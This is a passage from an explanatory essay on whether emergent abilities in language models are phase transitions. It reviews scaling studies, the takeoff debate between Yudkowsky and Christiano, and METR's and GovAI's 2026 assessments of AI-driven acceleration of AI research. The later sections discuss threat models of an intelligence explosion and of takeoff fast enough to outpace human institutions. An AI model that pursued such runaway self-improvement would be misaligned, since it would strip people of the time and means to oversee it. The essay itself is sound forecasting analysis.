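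Berti and colleagues also think Schaeffer and colleagues set too strict a threshold for identifying emergence in BIG-Bench. The criterion divides the total improvement across a series of models by the typical improvement from one model to the next, and counts a case as emergent only if the result exceeds 100. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would give a result of 8.5. The result is also weak evidence about gaps in ability, because it depends on how far apart the developers spaced their models.

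Wei and colleagues found several sharp rises, including in French–English translation, that remain even when answers get partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore not the whole explanation, but a sharp rise between two models far apart in size could still reflect any of the three kinds of change.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in an explainer on the dispute that the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters, because a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all. Researchers also devised the smoother scores only after seeing the jumps. A forecaster would have to find the right score beforehand, which is hard for a task such as planning a biological attack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

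### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gathered more data than these early studies by training over 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of text. They plotted test scores against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, instead of against size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

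On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold remained when Du and colleagues switched to smoother scores, such as the Brier score. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a 25 percent probability has a Brier score of 0.75, and models with a loss above the threshold did no better than that.

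Du and colleagues summarise the pattern with a formula in which the score above chance is zero until the loss L falls below a threshold η, and then equals some function f(L). The curve has a corner, as in a continuous transition, if f starts from zero at the threshold, and a gap if f starts from a positive value. They don't specify which, but they write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss falls below 2.2, which suggests a corner or a smooth bend. In standard scaling laws, the loss varies smoothly with model size, so a corner in the graph of score against loss would also appear in the graph of score against model size.

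The loss is also a result of training that developers don't set directly, and it doesn't fully determine what a model can do. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training Meta's Llama 2 on Basque text, with and without some English. The two versions became equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the one trained with English improved rapidly on multiple-choice tests, gaining eight points within 2,000 training steps. The loss at which an ability appears may therefore change with the training data.

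### Facts that a small model does not learn

A theory predicts both a threshold for recalling facts and the shape of that threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. Models below a critical size could recall almost none of the biographies, while those above it soon recalled more than 60 percent. Longer training barely helped the models below that size, and one with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The sharp change also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

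Their explanation is that a model has a limited capacity and divides it between web text and biographies so as to minimise its total loss. A unit of capacity spent on biographies always reduces the loss by the same amount, until the model has stored them all. A unit spent on web text helps less and less as the model learns more of it. Let M be the model's capacity and H the capacity that all the biographies would take up. Up to some critical capacity M₀, web text is always the better use, and the model stores no biographies. Above M₀, every extra unit goes to biographies until they are complete. The amount stored is therefore

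0 up to M₀, then M − M₀, and H from M₀ + H on.

If M₀ is 100 and H is 20, a model with a capacity of 110 knows half the biographies. The curve has a corner at each end of the rise, but no jump. Gu and colleagues write that the best allocation "can change discontinuously", but it changes continuously in their main example, where the loss on web text follows a power law. Comparing only two models, with capacities of 90 and 180, would still suggest a jump, because the first would know none of the biographies and the second would know all of them.

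The theory also predicts the threshold frequency above which a model learns a fact. This threshold should fall as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 1.28. The measured exponent was 1.15, so doubling a model's size allowed it to learn facts about 2.2 times rarer. In this case the change is sharp but predictable. Gu and colleagues expect it to be less visible in natural text, which contains facts of many kinds and frequencies, each with its own threshold.

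### The same training with different outcomes

Nearly all these graphs show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the training hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained their networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on longer ones.

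At many network sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. For example, if a failed run scores 5 percent and a successful one scores 90 percent, the average rises smoothly from 13.5 to 81.5 percent as the share of successful runs rises from 10 to 90 percent. No run scores between 5 and 90 percent, so the most common score jumps from one to the other when the share of successful runs passes one half.

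Zhao and colleagues trained models on the same task with the same data and found that scores rose almost in a straight line with size under one random seed but jumped under another. A developer who trains only one network per size may therefore see a jump, a steady rise or a zigzag, depending on the seeds.

Zhao and colleagues also scored the runs by a measure that varies continuously with the model's probabilities, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, instead of by the share of correct answers. The runs still fell into two groups.

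Repeating the full training of a large language model 80 times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the last layers random weights, and trained the models further on news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the data, most versions of the 500-million-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10 percent they split into two groups, and above 20 percent all of them scored around chance level or better. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level at 10 percent. A model that picks options at random would score 25 percent, so the split mostly reflects whether a model gives its answer in the required form. It is weaker evidence of a leap in knowledge or reasoning.

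### Is the split a first-order transition?

Results that fall into two groups, with few in between, resemble the two competing states at a first-order transition. The smoothly rising average also fits this comparison, because the average for the small block of locked spins also rises smoothly as the field changes.

For the block of spins, however, the odds of pointing up or down depend on the difference in free energy between the two states. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the odds may instead depend on where training starts, as the outcome does for the chain of three weights. If so, the share of successes measures how often a random start leads to the better solution, not which solution has the lower free energy.

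The two groups could also arise because some runs learn later than others. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. On a task that required repeating part of a sequence, seeds learned at very different points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average. All ten seeds succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models still had not learned the task when training ended.

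If models learn quickly but at random times, any snapshot will contain some that have learned and some that have not. Random timing also produced two misleading peaks in explosive percolation. It is a less likely explanation of Zhao and colleagues' results on addition, because they trained their models until performance on the shorter numbers had settled. But performance on longer numbers might still have improved later, as happens in grokking.

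Baherwani and colleagues also show that the change within a run is real. The probability of the correct token, a continuous score, rose sharply between two saved versions of the model, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one, the earlier one gained most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the network reorganised internally, evidence that Krakauer and colleagues had found lacking, though it covers only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters. It doesn't establish a jump in the physicists' sense, since an S-shaped training curve could also rise that fast.

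To call the transition first-order, researchers would have to vary something like the share of relevant training data and show that the two groups stay apart as the system grows. Bi and colleagues argue that parameter count cannot measure system size in such a test, because a wider or deeper network is a different kind of system rather than a larger sample of the same one. They therefore enlarged the task in their grokking experiments.

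Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change in the distribution itself. Successful runs first appeared when networks went from two layers to three, or from one attention head per layer to two. They interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task, which can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. But the number of layers can only change in whole steps, so varying it cannot distinguish a jump from a steep rise.

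### The densest series so far

Several more recent studies have trained models of closely spaced sizes or repeated the training many times, but few did both while measuring an ability.

*Skaling* (2026) has the finest spacing between model sizes among large series. It reports 125 training runs of models with 14 sizes from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, so each size is on average about 1.3 times the last. The runs also cover up to 16 amounts of training data. But their purpose was to fit formulas for the pretraining loss, which usually falls smoothly even if individual abilities appear abruptly. If a model acquires thousands of small skills at different points, each abrupt gain changes the average loss only slightly.

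*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tests networks at 19 closely spaced widths, from about 100,000 to 10 million parameters, with repeated runs on modular arithmetic. It measures the delay before a network generalises rather than its final performance. At one width, all of the first five seeds showed a delay, but only two of the next five did. Five runs can therefore be too few to show whether an outcome always occurs at a given size.

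| Study | Sizes | Runs per size | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, counting task | 8 widths and 5 depths | 250 | Accuracy on longer sequences |
| Baherwani and colleagues | 5 | 10 | Probability of the correct token |
| *Skaling* | 14 | 1 to 16, with different amounts of data | Pretraining loss |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 19 widths | 10 | Delay before generalising |

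According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared 1,186 existing models on six tests and 4,569 on another six, and found no sharp transition on any test. This is useful evidence about the field as a whole, but the models came from many developers who used different data and methods. If each model family jumped at a different size, pooling them would blur the jumps into a gradual rise.

Size may not be the right control parameter for some abilities. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* compares 35 models that learned to continue repeated patterns. They needed fewer updates to learn this when the training batches were larger or the texts were longer, but the number of parameters made no significant difference. For other abilities, the range of sizes tested is still too narrow to establish a phase transition. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual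 Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with one but draws no firm conclusion for this reason.

No series of language models published by late 2026 appears to show a gap in an ability that persists as the spacing between models shrinks. Nor does any appear to include enough repeated runs, with a second control parameter varied at several model sizes, to show whether the change keeps getting sharper. The data therefore establish steep rises and, in some cases, thresholds, but not which of the three kinds of change produces them.

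Gu and colleagues' experiment would be a good way to test whether a sudden rise is a ramp or a true jump, because the share of biographies in the training data is easy to vary. Their models with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies when these made up 30 percent of the data, and 80 percent of them when they made up 40 percent. The ratio of biographies to web text increases by 56 percent between those two settings. If the biographies would fill a fifth of a model's capacity, then by Gu and colleagues' formula, recall should go from none of the biographies to all of them as this ratio increases by about a third, whatever the size of the model. The whole rise could therefore fit between the two settings. Models trained at closely spaced shares in between would show whether the rise is a ramp. If it kept getting steeper in larger models whose biographies filled the same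 fraction of their capacity, the formula would be wrong, and a true jump would become more plausible.

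## From a phase transition to a forecast of sudden AI takeoff

Even if a forecaster knew that some ability would jump at a certain amount of training computation, they would still have to work out when developers will reach that amount and how much the jump would matter. These questions are central to the debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. People in that debate often speak of phase transitions and discontinuities, but they usually mean a change over time that is fast compared with recent progress.

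### Discontinuities measured in years

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a widely used measure of sudden progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things a person can.) AI Impacts calls an advance discontinuous if it pushes some measure of progress well above the earlier trend. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the old trend would have needed to reach the same level. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. AI Impacts found that discontinuities of more than about ten years are rare in technology. It found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, though it considers the question open.

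The size of a discontinuity depends on how fast the old trend was. A new model that adds 20 points to a test score is a ten-year discontinuity if the score had been rising by 2 points a year, but only a six-month one if it had been rising by 40. A fast-moving field can therefore make very large advances that hardly count as discontinuities.

A trend discontinuity also doesn't require a jump in anything the engineers control. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, took about 16 hours, while the fastest ships needed more than four days. Aircraft range had been growing for years, but it didn't affect the crossing time until it exceeded the width of the ocean.

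AI Impacts leaves out cases where a measure starts from zero, because going from nothing to something would count as infinitely many years of progress. This would exclude many emergent abilities. AI Impacts responds that an important new ability should also show up in some broader measure that was not at zero before, such as the ability to make a profit.

### A "phase change" in the rate of improvement

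*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model disagreements about AI risk, defines a discontinuity as a very large and sudden jump in AI capabilities, "not necessarily a mathematical discontinuity, but a phase change". The jump counts as a phase change because AI improves much faster than the previous trend implied. The definition doesn't require an order parameter or a limit of infinite size, so any of the physicists' three kinds of change could qualify.

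The model includes several routes to such a change. The last part of the design might be a "missing gear" that makes all the others useful. The project's example is a computer emulation of a whole brain, which would probably be of little use if it were only 99 percent complete. There might be only a few breakthroughs left, each of them large. Or developers might already own far more hardware than the first human-level system needs, and could then run many copies of it at once.

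The model treats an intelligence explosion separately. This is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes almost vertical on a graph against time. AI Impacts likewise notes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. The project sums up the views of three well-known participants, and of a sceptic, like this:

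| | Discontinuity near human level | Intelligence explosion | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant slower doublings first |
| Paul Christiano | No | Yes | Ever faster, after doublings that take about a year |
| Robin Hanson | No | No | The economy doubles every few weeks or months |
| Sceptic | No | No | The economy doubles over years or longer |

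Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect an explosion, but disagree about whether a discontinuity comes before it. Hanson expects neither, but what he forecasts would still transform the world within a few years.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated takeoff online in late 2021. Yudkowsky expected AI progress to speed up suddenly past some level of ability, because our ancestors' brains differed only modestly from those of other apes, yet humans took over the planet. Christiano replied that AI gets better gradually at every task one can measure, including improving AI without human help. He reasoned that AI would take over that work when it was only slightly faster than people, before it became much faster, so progress just after the handover would be about as fast as just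 before it.

One reader compared Yudkowsky's AI to a steam locomotive with a part missing. People can push it at walking pace, and once the part is in place it speeds up to 100 kilometres an hour. Nobody ever sees a locomotive with a top speed of 20. Another reader answered that the first steam engines were so poor that they could only pump water, and it took decades of improvement before one could move its own weight. The history of steam favours Christiano, but nuclear weapons are a good counterexample, since the first one could already destroy a city.

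A third reader found the exchange frustrating because Christiano seemed to be defending continuous models and Yudkowsky discrete events, as if the two were incompatible. Continuous systems can have phase changes, this reader pointed out, and gave boiling water as an example. The reader also proposed a simple equation for the quality of AI, a:

da/dt = h + ra.

Here h is the speed at which people improve AI, and r is how much AI's own quality adds to that speed. If a starts at zero, the pace of progress is h e^(rt). The table uses h = 1 and r = 1 per year.

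| Years | Pace of progress | Share of progress due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 4 | 75% |
| 2.1 | 8 | 88% |

The variable a rises almost linearly at first and exponentially later. The reader was right that a continuous model can switch from one regime to another. But this switch is a crossover rather than a first-order transition like boiling, because e^(rt) is analytic everywhere.

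Christiano accepted that his own models contain a similar switch, from exponential growth to faster growth. He expected AI's efficiency to double about once a year while people do the research, and about every six months once AI does most of it. After that he expected roughly hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the next doublings took six months, three months, six weeks and so on, infinitely many would fit into one year. The curve has a non-analytic point at the end of that year, although physical limits would stop the growth first. But it has no jump, because AI would pass through every level on the way.

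### A threshold in the feedback loop

The best case for calling an intelligence explosion a phase transition concerns the strength of the feedback. Let f be the level of AI, measured in multiples of its starting level, and suppose that

df/dt = f^(1+ε).

The solution is f = (1 − εt)^(−1/ε), or eᵗ when ε is zero. If ε is positive, growth is hyperbolic, and f becomes infinite at time 1/ε. If ε is negative, research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, and growth is slower than exponential.

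| Time | ε = −0.1 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |

With ε as the control parameter, there is a critical point at zero. A natural order parameter is 1 divided by the time until f becomes infinite. It is zero when ε is zero or negative, because f never becomes infinite, and it equals ε when ε is positive. The order parameter has a corner at the critical point but doesn't jump, so the transition is continuous, like that of the largest cluster's size in a random network.

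The columns are hard to tell apart during the first unit of time, but by time 9 the difference is enormous. This supports the worry about a threshold, since a small change in ε can decide whether growth runs away. But f doesn't suddenly leap when ε crosses the threshold. If ε were only 0.01, f would take 100 units of time to become infinite.

### Growth rates as phases

In 2022, the forecaster Ege Erdil used "phase transition" in yet another sense, to mean a change in the economy's growth rate. His phases are the periods of steady exponential growth into which Hanson, an economist, had divided economic history. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years or so under farming, and far faster since the Industrial Revolution.

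The transition from foraging to farming took about 1,000 years, or about 40 human generations. That was sudden by the standards of the foraging period, since it was less than half a percent of the time a foraging economy took to double. Sums of several exponentials fit Hanson's data well and are analytic everywhere, so the transitions in that data are crossovers in the physicists' sense.

Erdil estimated that the signs of a new transition appear less than half of the world economy's doubling time in advance. The economy now doubles about every 20 years, so there would be less than a decade's warning. If a transition came within a century or so, he put the chance that AI would cause it at about 65 percent.

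One reader objected that the word "phase" suggests a single law governs all the transitions, when there have been only two and their causes may have little in common. "Epochs" or "periods" would avoid that suggestion. Erdil conceded that the evidence he had presented was not enough to justify the word, but defended it because growth stayed slow in China and India for most of history, which he thought made more sense if a new way of producing things had to spread from place to place. Another reader doubted that farming and industry were separate phases, and thought one steadily accelerating curve might cover both. The first reader's objection seems right. We can learn from two past cases that growth rates sometimes change a lot, but not much about how abruptly the next change would happen.

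### From training computation to the calendar

None of these definitions converts a transition in training computation, or in any other input, into a length of time. The missing step is short. Suppose the input grows by a factor of G each year, and the change takes place while the input grows by a factor of W. After t years the input has grown by Gᵗ, so the change is complete when Gᵗ = W. It therefore takes

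t = ln W / ln G years.

A value of 5 for G is close to the growth in training computation for leading language models in the early 2020s. The future value of G depends partly on revenue, which pays for computation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the annualised growth in leading AI companies' revenue at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold in 2026. The table covers a similar range for G, although revenue and computation may grow at different rates.

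| Growth in input during the change | G = 3 | G = 5 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4.5 weeks | 3 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| Twofold | 7.6 months | 5.2 months | 4 months |
| Tenfold | 25 months | 17 months | 13 months |

The width of the change affects how long it takes much more than the growth rate does. Raising G from 3 to 8 roughly halves the durations in the table, while a change that spans a tenfold range takes about 24 times as long as one that spans 10 percent.

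The same formula converts the curves from earlier sections into timelines if we assume that each curve describes an ability, that the input grows fivefold a year, and that the distance past the transition is the fraction by which the input exceeds its critical value.

| Curve | Type of change | Rise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, 1/(1 + e^(−1000x)) | Crossover | 10% to 90% | 1 day |
| Two-dimensional magnet | Continuous | 0 to 69% | 2 days |
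| Square-root curve | Continuous | 0 to 50% | 7 weeks |
| Largest cluster in a random network | Continuous | 0 to 80% | 5 months |
| Landau's model with b = 0.01 | First-order | 0 to 8.7% | None |

The type of transition is a poor guide to how much ability increases in a week. In the table, the only true jump is the smallest rise, and the crossover is the fastest of the large rises.

### Changes that fall between two releases

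These times assume that someone trains a model at every level of input, but developers release models at intervals. If a company releases one every six months and its training computation grows fivefold a year, each model uses about 2.2 times as much computation as the last.

A change that spans a 10 percent increase in input then has only a 12 percent chance of containing a release. In the other 88 percent of cases, users see one model without the ability and the next with all of it. If the change spans a doubling of input, the chance that a model will show an intermediate level is 86 percent, or 43 percent with one release a year. A change that spans a tenfold increase will contain two or three such models at the original release rate.

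Even steady progress therefore reaches the public in steps. The newsletter Understanding AI reports estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest programming tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. The estimate was 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier.

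According to *METR Time Horizons*, these task lengths have recently doubled about every 3.5 months. A doubling in two months is therefore about six weeks ahead of the trend, which is a discontinuity of about an eighth of a year on AI Impacts' measure.

### Danger without a jump, and jumps without danger

A sudden takeoff doesn't require a first-order transition. If an ability can go from 10 to 90 percent with one day's growth in computation, a smooth curve doesn't help a government that takes six months to respond. A company's safety tests on its last model may also be no guide to the next one. And an ability can improve gradually for years but become dangerous only when it passes the level that some harmful task requires, just as planes improved gradually before they could cross the Atlantic. The danger depends on whether people have time to react, as in Steinhardt's argument about slow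 institutions.

The case for expecting a gradual takeoff allows for first-order transitions. A jump may be small, and jumps in thousands of separate skills can add up to a steady rise. Competition also makes large leaps less likely. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a useful thing is usually easier to make, so if many people are trying to make it, somebody will make the worse version first.

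It is less clear whether delay supports or weakens the forecast. A metastable state can delay a jump for a long time, which gives people more time to prepare, but the jump is then often larger. In the perceptron with ±1 weights, for example, message passing needs almost 20 percent more data than the best possible student. If the amount of data grew fivefold a year, this would delay the ability by about six weeks, unless somebody found a better algorithm first.

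### Intermediate scores in mathematics

Recent AI progress has probably been most dramatic in mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025, models won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

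FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, was launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 19 percent in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31 percent in January 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. Someone who saw only the first and last of these scores, 14 months apart, might have concluded that the ability jumped.

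A straight line through the July and January scores would have reached 97.6 percent after about 21 months, and an S-curve through the same points after about 19. The real score got there five to seven months sooner, which is a clear acceleration but a small discontinuity by AI Impacts' standards. The average also doesn't show what happened on each problem. Tier 4 has only a few dozen problems, so each one a model solves adds about two points, and the model's success on any single problem may well have been abrupt.

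### A change of level or of slope

Progress can get ahead of its trend in two ways. Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year. In a change of level, it gains 9 extra points at once and then goes back to rising by 10 a year. In a change of slope, it starts rising by 19 points a year. Both add 19 points in the first year, so we can't distinguish them by comparing the index at the start and end of that year. After two years, the first has added 29 points and the second 38.

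Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. On those measures, capability jumped once when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as before.

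Several smooth curves also fit individual measures well, so the data don't establish a break. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three focus mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training.

A more recent estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent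 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR's estimate is a ratio of two slopes. It means that in one year Anthropic made almost as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. This progress was spread over the year, so it is not a discontinuity of the kind AI Impacts looked for. Over such a short period, a change of level could look like a change of slope, for example if one unusually large model raised the scores and later models improved at the old pace. The public can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is getting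 harder in general.

A change of slope can matter more than a jump. Doubling the exponential growth rate of the relevant inputs squares G. If G rises from 5 to 25, a change that spans a tenfold increase in those inputs takes under nine months instead of 17.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold of this kind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. She thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the early-warning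 threshold. The pace of progress varies continuously, so nothing special need happen when it reaches exactly twice the old pace.

### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automated research could compress years of AI progress "into months or less". They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes a matter of weeks, according to Olson (2026) in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. If that means four weeks, progress would be 13 times as fast as normal. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times, a year's worth would take a little over six months.

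Part of their evidence is that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent in the five months to August 2026. The share would reach 90 percent by early 2027 if it followed an S-curve, or by September 2027 if it rose in a straight line. Two measurements can't distinguish these curves, let alone show whether there is a threshold. The researchers say an explosion is far from certain, since a shortage of computation, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that some of their tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

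The technology writer Ramez Naam had set out the opposite view a day earlier in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In the simplest kind of loop, each improvement in AI leads to further improvements worth a fraction g of the first, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − g) times the first improvement, as in Huberman and Hogg's search trees, and the loop sustains itself when g reaches 1. If Naam's estimate means that g is now between 0.1 and 0.2, feedback adds only 11 to 25 percent to each improvement. At g = 0.9, it would multiply each improvement by ten.

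Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, weakens this argument, though twice the old pace is still far from runaway growth. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

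Cotra estimates how much more research labour a doubled pace of AI capability progress would require. Capability depends on both training computation and software, so if only software progress sped up, it would have to be roughly two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. If the effect compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

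Her calculation also contains the best argument for Naam's side. Because ideas get harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing just to keep progress at twice its old pace. If that help stopped growing at tenfold, progress would gradually slow again. We therefore can't tell from a year of doubled progress whether ε in the feedback equation is positive or negative, just as the three columns of that table barely differ at first. The pace over the next year or two would be much more informative, especially if developers also reported how much computation and labour they used.
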